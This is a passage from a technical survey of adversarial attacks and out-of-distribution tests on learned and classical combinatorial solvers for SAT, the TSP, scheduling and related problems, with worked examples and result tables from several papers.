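The permitted changes add to the imbalance. The two changes allowed for unsatisfiable formulas, deleting a literal and adding a clause, never reduce the number of clauses that an assignment leaves unsatisfied. Deleting a literal can make a true clause false but never the reverse, and adding a clause doesn't affect the existing ones. If NeuroSAT looks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, these changes mostly push it towards the correct answer.

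The edits to a satisfiable formula must preserve one solution, but they can eliminate others. In the small example, three deletions reduced the number of solutions from five to two. SR formulas often have few solutions to begin with. Mojžíšek and colleagues report a median of seven for formulas with 3 to 40 variables. An attack may therefore leave fewer solutions for a network to find, which could make the formula harder for other solvers too.

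A fairer test on unsatisfiable formulas would include changes that loosen them. If an attacker knows a set of clauses that contradict one another, they can remove any of the other clauses or add literals to them, and the formula will stay unsatisfiable. Such changes can bring some assignments closer to satisfying the whole formula, so they might mislead a network that searches for solutions. A network that resists deleted literals and added clauses might still fail under these changes.

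Users can also catch a wrong "satisfiable" answer more easily than a wrong "unsatisfiable" one. When NeuroSAT answers "satisfiable", a program can extract an assignment from its embeddings and check it against every clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no assignment will pass. NeuroSAT provides nothing comparable to check when it answers "unsatisfiable", and attacks are likely to produce wrong "unsatisfiable" answers more easily.

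## Attacks on travelling-salesman and other optimisation solvers

An attack on a satisfiability solver can keep one satisfying assignment or one contradiction in place while changing the rest of the formula. This is harder for optimisation problems, because a small edit can change which solution is best. Suppose four cities are at the corners of a square and a fifth is close to the centre. The shortest tour visits the fifth city between the two bottom corners if it is just below the centre, and between the two top corners if it is just above. An attacker who moved the city from below to above and still treated the old tour as correct would count a perfect solver as wrong.

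Attackers can avoid this by making only edits whose effect on the best solution they can calculate, or edits that cannot make that solution worse. Instead of editing test instances, they can also search for any instance that a solver handles badly.

### Adding a city to a solved map

The attack that Geisler and colleagues designed for TSP solvers starts from a map whose shortest tour a classical solver has already found, and adds new cities to it. For a new city $Z$ and two existing cities $A$ and $B$, let

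$$\Delta(A,B) = d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) - d(A,B),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two cities. This is the extra length of going from $A$ to $B$ by way of $Z$.

If cities $P$ and $Q$ are next to each other on the shortest tour, and $\Delta(P,Q)$ is smaller than $\Delta(A,B)$ for every other pair of cities, then inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ gives the shortest tour of the enlarged map. The comparison must include pairs that are not next to each other on the old tour, because the new shortest tour might connect cities that the old one did not.

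The proof is by contradiction. Let $L$ be the length of the old shortest tour, so the tour with $Z$ inserted has length $L + \Delta(P,Q)$. Suppose the enlarged map has a shorter tour, in which $Z$ comes between cities $A$ and $B$. Removing $Z$ and going straight from $A$ to $B$ saves $\Delta(A,B)$, which leaves a tour of the original cities shorter than $L + \Delta(P,Q) - \Delta(A,B)$. By the condition, $\Delta(P,Q)$ is at most $\Delta(A,B)$, with equality if $A$ and $B$ are $P$ and $Q$. This tour is therefore shorter than $L$, which is impossible because $L$ is the length of the shortest tour of those cities.

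On the unit square, a new city at (0.5, −0.1) lies just below the bottom side. Visiting it between the two bottom corners adds about 0.0198 to the tour, while visiting it between any other pair of corners would add at least 0.304. The rule applies, and the shortest tour now has length 4.0198. The table shows the extra length for this city and two others.

| New city | Bottom side | Cheapest other side | Either diagonal |
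|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.1) | 0.020 | 0.718 | 0.304 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.166 | 0.443 | 0.029 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0 |

A city at the centre fails the condition because it lies on both diagonals and would add no length to either. But the old tour does not use the diagonals, and a tour that did would be longer overall. The shortest tour through all five cities has length 4.414, and inserting the centre between the two bottom corners achieves it. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the inserted tour to be the shortest.

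Geisler and colleagues relax the condition for cities on a flat map, using the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the cities. The shortest tour visits the hull cities in their order around the hull. Inserting $Z$ between two hull cities that are not neighbours on the hull would break this order, so the attacker can leave such pairs out of the comparison. (The attacker must use the hull of the enlarged map, but ignore $Z$ itself when deciding which cities are neighbours.) In the square, this removes the diagonals. The city at (0.5, 0.3) then passes, although it failed the original condition. The city at the centre still fails, because all four sides tie.

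The check takes little computation, because a map with 20 cities has only 190 pairs to compare and the attacker doesn't need to run a solver again. After adding a city, the attacker can use the new shortest tour as the starting point for adding the next.

Within these rules, the attack searches for positions for the new cities that mislead the network. City coordinates are continuous, so the attack can follow the gradient of the loss without introducing fractional edges, which it needed for formulas. It must keep each new city where the condition holds. For ConvTSP, the loss measures how far the predicted connections differ from those of the known best tour. For DTSP, which predicts whether a tour within a target length exists, comparing the target with the new shortest length gives the correct answer.

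### What five added cities do to DTSP and ConvTSP

By adding five cities, Geisler and colleagues could make DTSP wrongly answer "no" in most of the cases where a tour within the target length existed, even though the attacker already had such a tour.

The rule for adding cities may help to explain this. DTSP's scores on unaltered maps look like those of a program that estimates the shortest length with a typical error of 2.4%. If its estimate depends partly on the number of cities, added cities will raise it. Going from 20 to 25 random cities lengthens the shortest tour by about 12%, if length grows with the square root of the number of cities. But the rule tends to add cities that lengthen the tour less than random ones would. The city added below the square lengthened it by only 0.5%. A program that estimated length from the number of cities would therefore overestimate it on the altered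 maps and answer "no" too often. Researchers could check this by comparing DTSP's errors with how much the added cities lengthened each tour.

For ConvTSP, the attack raised the optimality gap to more than 2%. Geisler and colleagues compare this with a simple insertion rule that needs no training and has a gap of about 2.3% on unaltered maps. Joshi and colleagues had reported gaps of 0.6% or less for ConvTSP on unaltered maps with 20 cities, so the attack removed most of the network's advantage over the insertion rule.

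That comparison favours the insertion rule because the attack chose cities to mislead ConvTSP, not the rule. A search for maps on which the insertion rule does badly would raise its gap too. Map size could also contribute, because a network trained only on 20-city maps might do worse on 25 cities wherever the extra five are. Adding five cities at random permitted positions would separate the effect of the attack from that of size.

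Newer networks also have this weakness. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, attacked POMO, a widely used solver that builds a tour one city at a time, and found that its tours became much worse on altered maps. They then train networks to resist such attacks. They note that in practice there may be nobody trying to break a routing solver, and use "attacker" to mean any method of generating instances on which the current network does badly.

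Most of this evidence comes from networks that are related to one another. Zhou and colleagues observe that attacks on routing solvers have mostly targeted those that build a solution step by step. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends the attacks to problems with two or three objectives, but all three solvers it targets are built on POMO.

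### Edits that cannot make the best solution worse

The city-insertion rule works only for the TSP and must start from an optimal tour. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids both limits with a method called ROCO. ROCO uses only edits that cannot make the best solution worse, so it never has to compute that solution, before or after the edit.

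Two kinds of edit guarantee that the best solution gets no worse. The first loosens the constraints. If a schedule has to finish job A before starting job B, and the attacker removes that requirement, every schedule that was allowed before is still allowed. The second lowers some of the costs, for example by halving the distance between two cities. Every tour is then the same length as before or shorter.

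Write $c(x, Q)$ for the cost of solution $x$ on instance $Q$, $f(Q)$ for the solver's solution and $x^*$ for the best one. A tilde marks the instance after the edit and its best solution. An attack succeeds if

$$c(\tilde{x}^*, \tilde{Q}) \le c(x^*, Q) \quad\text{and}\quad c(f(\tilde{Q}), \tilde{Q}) > c(f(Q), Q).$$

The allowed edits never raise the best possible cost, so the attacker only has to run the solver before and after the edit and check whether its cost has gone up. If it has, the gap between the solver's cost and the best cost must have grown. The edit did not force this increase, because the solver's earlier solution is still available at the same cost or less.

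The unit square again gives a small example. Starting from the bottom left corner, the nearest-neighbour rule goes to the nearest unvisited city each time and follows the sides, for a tour of length 4. Halving the distance between the bottom left and top right corners, from 1.414 to 0.707, makes the top right corner the nearest city, so the rule goes there first. It must then cross the other diagonal to visit the remaining two corners, and its tour has length 4.12. The shortest tour still follows the sides and has length 4, so this one edit raises the rule's optimality gap from zero to 3%.

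The definition is conservative. An edit can make a much better solution possible while the solver still returns its previous solution, with the same objective value. The solver's optimality gap has then grown, but the attack doesn't count as a success.

### How ROCO searches

Geisler and colleagues attack a solver by following a gradient through its neural network, which is impossible with a classical solver. Lu and colleagues treat every solver as a black box. Their attack only needs to run the solver and read the objective value of its solution, so it works the same way on learned and classical solvers.

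Their main attacker is a GNN trained by reinforcement learning. It takes the current instance as a graph and picks an edge to change by choosing one end and then the other. The solver then runs on the edited instance, and the attacker's reward is the increase in the solver's cost. This repeats until the attacker reaches its edit limit. The researchers train it on 50 instances for each problem and size and test it on 10 or 20 others. During testing, it chooses its edits by beam search.

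As a control, a random baseline makes the same number of edits at random and keeps the result, whatever it is. Lu and colleagues also tried searches without learning, such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs.

### Learned and classical solvers under the same attack

One test problem was the asymmetric TSP, in which the distance between two cities can depend on the direction of travel. The attacker could halve distances. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on two simple rules, LKH-3, and a learned solver called MatNet. The table gives the change in average tour length, calculated from the lengths they report.

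| Solver | 20 cities, random edits | 20 cities, attack | 100 cities, random edits | 100 cities, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | −1.1% | +12.9% | −0.2% | +5.0% |
| Farthest insertion | −1.5% | +8.6% | −0.1% | +4.9% |
| MatNet | −2.6% | +0.6% | −0.3% | +2.0% |
| LKH-3 | −2.7% | +0.1% | −0.3% | +0.6% |

Random edits shortened every solver's tours, as expected when some distances halve, but the attack lengthened them. The two rules that involve no learning degraded most, and the learned solver came much closer to LKH-3 than to either of them. This comparison, which the ConvTSP experiment lacked, shows that farthest insertion looks steady only when nobody attacks it.

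MatNet still did worse than LKH-3. The attack cannot make the shortest possible tour longer, and that tour was at most as long as the one LKH-3 found on the unaltered map. At 100 cities, MatNet's tours under attack were therefore at least 7% longer than the shortest possible on average. The gap was already at least 5% before the attack.

The learned attacker was usually the most effective, but only by a small margin. Against MatNet at 100 cities, it raised the average tour length by 2.0%, compared with 1.8% for simulated annealing. Most of the damage comes from the search itself and little from the choice of method, so researchers testing their own solver could start with simulated annealing, which is simpler.

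### Schedules that get longer when constraints disappear

Lu and colleagues also attacked three hand-designed rules for scheduling jobs in a data centre, where some jobs have to wait for others. The attacker could only remove these dependencies. On instances with 50 jobs, the attack made schedules 14% longer for a rule called Tetris, 9% longer for a rule that prioritises the longest chain of dependent jobs, and 1% longer for a shortest-job-first rule.

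They nevertheless describe Tetris as the most robust of the three at this size, because its schedules were still the shortest after the attack. A solver can be robust in this sense just by being good to begin with. If robustness instead means that the attack changes a solver's results very little, Tetris was the least robust. Even random removals made its schedules 4% longer.

This behaviour has been known since the 1960s. *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) studied list scheduling, in which each machine that becomes free takes the first task on a fixed list that is ready to start. WordDisk's *List scheduling* gives an example with three machines and tasks that take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours, in that order on the list. If the 4-hour tasks have to wait until the 2-hour ones are done, one machine has nothing else to do after two hours and starts the 9-hour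 task, and all the tasks are finished after 12 hours. If the 4-hour tasks don't have to wait, the machines take them first because they are earlier on the list, so the 9-hour task starts only after seven hours and the schedule takes 16. The 12-hour schedule is still allowed, but the rule no longer produces it.

Graham proved that with $n$ identical machines, dropping dependencies can lengthen such a schedule by a factor of at most $2 - 1/n$, and that some cases come arbitrarily close to this limit. For three machines the limit is about 1.67. A simple hand-written rule, with no training data or spurious features, can therefore fail the kind of test that ROCO applies.

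### Gurobi under a time limit

In ROCO's most quoted result, Lu and colleagues report that Gurobi's performance can fall by more than 20% under a time limit. Gurobi is a commercial solver that finds provably optimal solutions given enough time.

The problem is a variant of maximum coverage. In the ordinary version, the solver chooses a limited number of sets to maximise the total weight of the elements in them. In the variant, each element is black or white, and the solver has to cover as much black weight as it can without covering more than a fixed number of white elements. The attacker adds black elements to sets, which can improve the best possible solution but cannot make it worse.

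On the smallest instances, with 30 sets and a one-second limit, the attack reduced the weight that Gurobi covered from 18.9 to 14.3, a loss of 24%. Random edits raised it to 19.2. On the two larger sizes, with limits of two and five seconds, the attack reduced the covered weight by about 12%. On ordinary maximum coverage, the reduction was only about 1%. The 24% loss comes from one problem at one size, with ten test instances.

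A simple greedy rule for the same variant lost 5% under attack on the smallest instances. It covered a weight of 17.1 on the instances designed to attack it, more than Gurobi covered on the instances designed to attack Gurobi. Without a time limit, Gurobi would find the best solution to all of these instances, including those where the greedy rule fails. When Lu and colleagues ran Gurobi without a limit, it took much longer on the attacked instances than on the originals. The attack therefore worsened Gurobi's solutions by making the instances take too long to solve within the time limit.

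The same thing happened to CBC, an open-source solver, on ordinary maximum coverage. With time limits of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, it lost about 30% of the weight, and on some instances it found no solution. A user who could wait a minute might not notice either problem.

### Searching for slow instances

If exact solvers fail by being slow, an attacker can try to increase their running time directly. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, do this without starting from a test instance. They describe an instance by a list of numbers, time the solver on it, and use a general-purpose optimiser to propose new lists whose instances might take longer to solve.

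For satisfiability, each formula has 200 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals, so the list has 3,000 entries, each of which is one of 400 possible literals. For the TSP, the list contains the 190 distances between 20 cities, which need not correspond to points on a flat map. The optimiser's only information about the problem is the running times, and it has no access to the solver's code, gradients or known hard instances.

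The researchers first choose a size at which a random instance takes a tenth or a fifth of a second to solve. They try twenty optimisers with 15,000 solver runs each, then give the best of them 100,000 runs. Random sampling with the same number of runs serves as the control. Finally, they measure the winning instances again on a single computer, because some that had seemed slow on a busy shared cluster were not.

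Nobody can measure hardness in this way without saying which solver it refers to. Fravel and colleagues point out that for any single instance there is an algorithm that has the answer stored and returns it immediately. They therefore define the hardness of an instance $I$ for a solver $S$ as the time $S$ takes to solve it. If they want something closer to general hardness, they use several solvers and take the fastest:

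$$\min_i \text{time}(S_i, I).$$

An instance then counts as hard only if all the solvers are slow on it. The table compares solving times, in seconds, for the hardest instances from the guided search and the random control. The TSP and Hamiltonian cycle times come from random seeds that the search had not used.

| Problem | Solver | Random control | Guided search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 200 variables | Fastest of three | 0.47 | 12.0 | 26 |
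| TSP, 20 cities | Concorde | 0.79 | 7.99 | 10 |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 nodes | Concorde | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs on 5 machines | CP Optimizer | 4.50 | 238.6 | 53 |

(The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a graph contains a route that visits every node once and returns to the start. In the flow shop problem, each job passes through the machines in the same order, and the solver schedules them to finish as early as possible.)

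The gain was large for three of the problems and small for the fourth. The search found a formula that took about 1,000 times as long to solve as a typical random formula of the same size, which took about 0.01 seconds. It also took 13 times as long as a random formula near the satisfiability threshold, where random formulas are hardest. Another formula the search found was harder than 78% of the 498 competition formulas of similar size. The competition formulas that were at least as hard all came from families that experts had designed to be hard.

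A solver could look very fast on 100,000 random flow shop instances and still take nearly four minutes on an instance unlike any of them. Average scores on random instances miss such cases for classical solvers as well as learned ones.

Instances found by these attacks are often hard for only one solver or one kind of solver. The formula that took the three solvers at least 12 seconds took march, which works differently, 0.63 seconds. When Fravel and colleagues added march to the solvers under attack, the search found formulas that all four were slow on, though the fastest solver needed only 1.36 seconds. In the flow shop problem with six jobs and four machines, the solver CP-SAT took 18.2 seconds on an instance that CP Optimizer solved in 0.33 seconds. But with eight jobs, an instance found by attacking CP Optimizer was also too hard for CP-SAT to solve within a minute.

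An instance may be hard for a solver only with particular random seeds. Concorde took 10 seconds to solve one 20-city map with the seeds used in the search for hard instances, but 1.3 seconds with new seeds. An attack on a learned solver that starts from random embeddings, as some satisfiability networks do, could similarly mislead researchers unless they repeat the test with new embeddings.

Fravel and colleagues used about 184,000 processor hours to search all four problems, much of it to compare optimisers. They estimate that their recommended procedure will take a few hundred to a few thousand hours per problem. They propose that every experimental paper report the hardest instances such a search finds.

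A learned solver such as DTSP runs for a fixed number of rounds, so it takes about equally long on all maps of the same size, and running time is the wrong thing for the search to maximise. The search could instead maximise the optimality gap, using Concorde to find the best tour. Concorde solves ordinary 20-city maps so quickly that the network would probably take longer.

### Slow answers and wrong answers

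Concorde takes noticeably longer on a map that is hard for it, but its answer is still correct. If the user stops Gurobi early, it reports its best solution so far and a limit on how much better any other could be. A learned solver gives no such sign of difficulty. A wrong "no" from DTSP looks the same as a correct one. ConvTSP returns a valid tour whose length anyone can check, but its output doesn't indicate whether a much shorter one exists.

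An exact solver may also be slow because it has to prove that its tour is the shortest, which the user may not need. Fravel and colleagues ran a simple local search 300 times on the 20-city map that took Concorde 8 seconds, and 262 of the runs ended within 1% of the shortest tour. Good tours were therefore easy to find, and Concorde apparently used its time to prove that no better one existed. A learned solver might do well on this map because it doesn't have to provide a proof. Conversely, instances that are hard for a network can be easy for Concorde. Geisler and colleagues describe what their attacks find as "hard, model-specific instances".

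Hand-designed heuristics such as nearest neighbour, farthest insertion and list scheduling also return poor solutions quickly and without warning. LKH-3 does so less often, but it does not prove that its tours are optimal either. Concorde and Gurobi protect users from this problem by running until they have proved a solution optimal.

### Which failures come from learning

A successful attack on a network is not always evidence of a learned shortcut, because searches also find bad instances for hand-designed heuristics that researchers have analysed for decades. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs that generate such instances, then simplified the programs by hand.

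One of Nikoleit and colleagues' targets was Best-Fit, a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible. It puts each arriving item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. When items arrive in random order, the worst instances previously known made Best-Fit use 1.3 times as many bins as necessary on average. Nikoleit and colleagues found instances that raised this to 1.5.

Their construction uses six items that each fill a sixth of a bin and seven that each fill a seventh. The items exactly fill two bins if each bin holds only one size. A bin with both sizes can never be exactly full, so mixing sizes wastes space and makes a third bin necessary. Best-Fit therefore needs three bins in all but 2 of the 1,716 possible orders, the two in which all the items of one size arrive before any of the other.

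Best-Fit has a proven worst-case limit, which trained networks usually lack. Dósa and Sgall proved in 2014 that it never needs more than about 1.7 times the best possible number of bins, so the search for bad instances can only narrow the range between 1.5 and 1.7. Nobody has a comparable limit for ConvTSP or MatNet, so an attack that raises the gap by 2% doesn't show how much further a better attack could raise it.

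To attribute a failure to learning, researchers need to attack a hand-designed solver of the same kind with the same attack budget. By that test, MatNet's failures are unremarkable compared with those of simple rules and only somewhat worse than those of LKH-3. The case against DTSP is stronger because it answers a yes-or-no question. A hand-designed program that found no tour within the target could report that it did not know, while DTSP answers "no". But that difference comes from the task DTSP was given, and a network could also learn to produce a tour.

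A more direct test changes only how the network is trained. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of MatNet on new random instances throughout and another on a fixed set of 10,000. At 100 cities, the attack lengthened the first copy's tours by 2.0% and the second's by 2.2%, and the differences at 20 and 50 cities were in the same direction. They conclude that a large supply of new instances makes a network more robust. However, the effect is small compared with the damage that occurred under both kinds of training, and it was measured on just 20 test maps at each size.

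## Tests on larger, harder and differently structured instances

An out-of-distribution test uses instances that differ from a solver's training data. Researchers choose these instances without looking at the solver's mistakes, whereas an attack searches for instances that one particular solver gets wrong. The instances may be larger, as when a network trained on formulas with 40 variables has to solve one with 400. They may be harder at the same size because the constraints leave fewer solutions. Or they may have a different structure, as when a network trained on random clauses has to solve a formula that encodes a timetable. Many tests change several of these properties at once, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it.

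### The satisfiability threshold

In random 3-SAT every clause has three literals drawn at random, and in random 4-SAT it has four. The clause ratio, or number of clauses per variable, can give away whether a random formula is satisfiable. With $k$ literals per clause, a formula with $N$ variables and ratio $\alpha$ has on average

$$\left(2\,(1-2^{-k})^{\alpha}\right)^N$$

satisfying assignments. As $N$ grows, this average shrinks to zero if $\alpha$ is above 5.19 for 3-SAT or 10.74 for 4-SAT, so almost no large formula above those ratios is satisfiable. The true thresholds are lower, at 4.267 and 9.931. Just above them, a few formulas with an enormous number of solutions keep the average up while nearly all the others have none.

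Random formulas are hardest near the threshold. Well below it, there are so many solutions that most searches find one, and well above it, contradictions are easy to find. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) show that on formulas with 75 variables, the number of guesses made by the classical solver MiniSat peaks sharply near 4.26 clauses per variable.

Part of the reason is how the solutions are arranged. At low ratios of clauses to variables, a search can move from one solution to another by changing a few variables at a time. Above a certain ratio (3.86 for 3-SAT and 9.38 for 4-SAT), the solutions split into separate clusters, and moving between them means changing many variables at once. Some variables may also be frozen, meaning they have the same value in every solution of a cluster. A search that sets a few of them wrongly can't repair the mistake with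 small changes.

Skenderi and colleagues explain that the solutions of 3-SAT split up differently from those of 4-SAT. Existing algorithms can solve typical 3-SAT formulas quite close to the threshold, but getting equally close seems impossible with four or more literals per clause. In graph colouring, where each node gets one of $q$ colours and no two neighbours may match, three colours behave like 3-SAT and five like 4-SAT. The thresholds are an average of 4.687 neighbours per node for three colours and 13.669 for five. Most earlier work on learned solvers used only the easier versions of these problems.

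### Harder formulas of the same size

Skenderi and colleagues built their benchmark around these thresholds. It has 3-SAT formulas at 21 clause-to-variable ratios from 3.0 to 5.0 and 4-SAT formulas at 21 ratios from 8.0 to 10.0, in five sizes from 16 to 256 variables. For each problem, they trained and tested the networks on separate formulas from the same mix of ratios and sizes. Comparing the two problems therefore shows the effect of hardness without a mismatch between training and test data, although the 4-SAT training set was half as large.

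A solver gets credit only for a satisfying assignment. The version of NeuroSAT in this benchmark gives each variable a probability of being true, and is trained to make it more likely that every clause contains a true literal. QuerySAT, a later network, also proposes an assignment in each round and gets feedback on how well that assignment satisfies the clauses.

The strongest classical solver in the comparison was focused Metropolis search (FMS). It picks a random variable from a random unsatisfied clause and flips the variable if this does not increase the number of unsatisfied clauses. It sometimes also accepts a flip that increases the number, which helps it escape local minima. For 3-SAT, the probability of accepting such a flip is 37% if it adds one unsatisfied clause and 14% if it adds two.

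The table shows the share of satisfiable formulas that each solver solved. Formulas with 512 or 1,024 variables are larger than any in the training data.

| Solver | 3-SAT, up to 256 | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, up to 256 | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.48% | 71.09% | 47.52% | 15.31% |
| QuerySAT | 92.38% | 89.56% | 66.57% | 59.98% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75% | 95.28% | 82.61% | 81.32% |
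| FMS | 99.98% | 99.76% | 95.15% | 98.60% |

On formulas with up to 256 variables, QuerySAT is less than eight percentage points behind FMS on 3-SAT but almost 29 points behind on 4-SAT. Someone who tested only on 3-SAT could conclude that the networks had nearly caught up with FMS. The scores slightly overstate FMS's performance, because a formula counts as satisfiable only if one of the solvers found a solution, and a longer run of FMS supplied most of the solutions. Satisfiable formulas that FMS fails to solve are therefore likely to be left out of the count.

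*A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2026) offers an explanation for why networks do worse on harder formulas. It proves that the graphs of random formulas contain bottlenecks, where information from many distant nodes has to pass through a few edges, and that these bottlenecks tighten as the formulas get harder. An embedding has a fixed length, so some of that information is lost. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) concerns a different limit, which is that a GNN cannot tell some formulas apart.

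### What an average over clause ratios hides

The scores above average over easy and hard ratios. To find where each solver stops working, Skenderi and colleagues estimated its algorithmic threshold, the ratio below which it solves nearly all large random formulas and above which it solves almost none. They plotted the share solved against the ratio for several formula sizes. The drop gets steeper as the formulas grow, and they used the point where the curves cross as the estimate. If a solver gets worse with size at every ratio tested, the curves don't cross and there is only an upper limit on the threshold.

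| Solver | 3-SAT | 4-SAT | 3-colouring | 5-colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability threshold | 4.267 | 9.931 | 4.687 | 13.669 |
| FMS | 4.2 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | at most 3.48 | at most 10 |
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most 8.1 | – | – |
| rPI-GNN | – | – | at most 4.0 | at most 11.4 |

(rPI-GNN is a network for graph colouring. For QuerySAT, the researchers translated the colouring problems into formulas.)

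These thresholds almost reproduce the scores on large formulas. Thirteen of the 3-SAT ratios, from 3.0 to 4.2, are below the satisfiability threshold. A solver that solved every formula up to a ratio of 3.8 and none beyond it would succeed at nine of the 13 ratios and score 69%, close to NeuroSAT's 71%. The same calculation for QuerySAT on 4-SAT gives 12 of 20 ratios, or 60%, which matches its score. A score of 71% can therefore mean that a solver handles all the easy formulas and almost none of the hard ones.

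The score also depends on which clause-to-variable ratios the test includes. The 3-SAT ratios start at 70% of the satisfiability threshold, but the 4-SAT ratios start at 81%, so the 4-SAT test contains a smaller proportion of easy formulas. If the 4-SAT ratios also started at 70%, at 7.0, NeuroSAT's calculated score on large 4-SAT formulas would be 40% instead of 10%. The gap from its 69% on 3-SAT would then be 29 percentage points instead of 59.

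NeuroSAT's own threshold falls from 89% of the satisfiability threshold on 3-SAT to at most 82% on 4-SAT, and QuerySAT's falls from 96% to 92%. FMS stays at about 98 or 99% on both. By this measure, which doesn't depend on the mix of clause-to-variable ratios, the networks do worse on the harder problem, but by less than the drop in their raw scores.

### Larger formulas

A network that runs for a fixed number of rounds will do worse on large formulas simply because it stops too early. Skenderi and colleagues therefore used $2N$ rounds for a formula with $N$ variables. On 3-SAT, NeuroSAT did much better this way than with 32 rounds at every size. They also gave the classical searches more steps on larger formulas. Doubling the number of variables doubles both the number of rounds and the work in each round, so the running time roughly quadruples.

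Even with the extra rounds, NeuroSAT's score on 4-SAT fell from 48% to 15% on formulas larger than those it had trained on. The networks were also slower than the classical solvers, even without counting training time. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and a ratio of 4.1, FMS and simulated annealing took about 1.8 seconds on average, NeuroSAT took 15 seconds and QuerySAT took 134 seconds. On 4-SAT at a ratio of 9.4, FMS took 3.8 seconds and QuerySAT took more than five minutes.

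A learned solver can do worse on larger instances even when they match its training data. The colouring network rPI-GNN trains from scratch on each graph it has to colour, so no graph is outside its training distribution. With three colours, it still coloured only 70% of the colourable graphs with 512 or 1,024 nodes, compared with 92% of those with up to 256 nodes.

Instance size matters more closer to the threshold. Skenderi and colleagues ran FMS without a time limit on random graphs known to have a 5-colouring. With an average of 12.5 neighbours per node, the number of steps per node levels off as the graphs grow. With 13.0 neighbours, it nearly doubles when the number of nodes doubles. With 13.5, it increases more than 200-fold from 1,000 to 2,000 nodes, according to their fitted curve. A solver can therefore appear to scale well if the large instances used to test it are easy.

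### Formulas from other generators

Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, tested how GNNs handle changes in formula structure. They trained GNNs on formulas from seven generators: SR, random 3-SAT, two that imitate features of industrial formulas, and three that encode graph problems such as finding a clique. Each generator has an easy level and a medium level with larger formulas.

When training and test formulas came from the same generator, the networks' yes-or-no answers were mostly accurate. NeuroSAT scored at least 96% on all seven easy datasets. On formulas from a different generator, NeuroSAT and the other network in this test usually did much worse, although training on SR helped. They also did poorly on formulas larger than those they had trained on, but better on smaller ones.

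Networks that had to find a satisfying assignment transferred better, at least on easy formulas. NeuroSAT transferred well to other datasets after training on SR, random 3-SAT or either of the datasets that imitate industrial formulas, but not after training on any of the three graph problems. Li, Guo and Si suggest that in those cases it had learned features of the particular graphs instead of a general way to search.

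One of the industrial imitations, called CA, may also contain a cue. Its formulas have 13 to 15 clauses per variable, and the clauses have four or five literals. With 13 clauses of four literals per variable, a formula with 40 variables is satisfiable with a probability of at most

$$\left(2 \times (15/16)^{13}\right)^{40} \approx 0.3\%,$$

and the probability is even lower for larger formulas. With five literals per clause, the same calculation leaves plenty of room for solutions. If each formula uses a single clause length, as the description of the generator suggests, that length almost gives the answer away.

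The results fit this suspicion. From the easy to the medium level, NeuroSAT's accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.6% on CA but fell from 96% to 78% on SR. Yet when it had to produce an assignment, it solved only 71% of the satisfiable medium CA formulas. Relying on clause length would not help a network on random 3-SAT, where every clause has three literals.

A change in structure can lower a learned solver's accuracy even when it makes the formulas easier for a classical solver. As a classical solver searches, it records new clauses that follow from the original ones. Adding these clauses to the formula doesn't remove any solutions, and it lets a classical solver finish within a few steps. But when Li, Guo and Si added them to medium 3-SAT formulas, the share that NeuroSAT solved fell from 42% to 17%. A copy trained on formulas with such clauses solved 39%. (The table's caption swaps the two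 kinds of training, but the text makes clear which is which.)

*Bridging Crypto with ML-based Solvers* (2025) tests learned methods on a more practical problem, formulas that encode attacks on ciphers, and finds that the methods have trouble generalising from one cryptographic algorithm or instance size to another.

### Instances from competitions and public libraries

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far for optimisation problems. It covers eight problems and 16 learned solvers, with test instances from competitions, public libraries and earlier research. The easy sets contain once-challenging instances that the best classical solvers now handle well, while the hard sets contain instances that are still open or take a lot of computation. Each solver had one hour per instance.

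Besides independent sets, the TSP and vehicle routing, the problems include the dominating set problem, which is to find the fewest nodes such that every other node is next to one of them. In facility location and the p-median problem, the solver chooses where to place facilities and which customers each one serves. In job-shop scheduling, it assigns tasks to machines, and in the Steiner tree problem, it connects certain nodes of a network at the lowest total edge weight.

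Feng and colleagues calculate the gap by dividing the excess cost by the solver's own cost instead of the best known cost, so it cannot exceed 100%. They also assign a gap of 100% when a solver returns no valid solution. The table gives the average gap of the classical solver, the best neural network and the best program written by a language model. Choosing the best learned method separately for each cell makes the learned methods look better than they would in practice, because a user would not know in advance which one to pick.

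| Problem | Classical, easy | Network, easy | Written program, easy | Classical, hard | Network, hard | Written program, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | 1.51% | 6.29% | 1.30% | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Dominating set | 0.00% | 66.21% | 6.19% | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |
| TSP | 0.03% | 2.51% | 5.65% | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 0.11% | 1.97% | 3.86% | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
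| Facility location | 0.00% | 3.22% | 7.31% | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
| p-median | 0.53% | 42.91% | 2.84% | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0.00% | 12.78% | 5.05% | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
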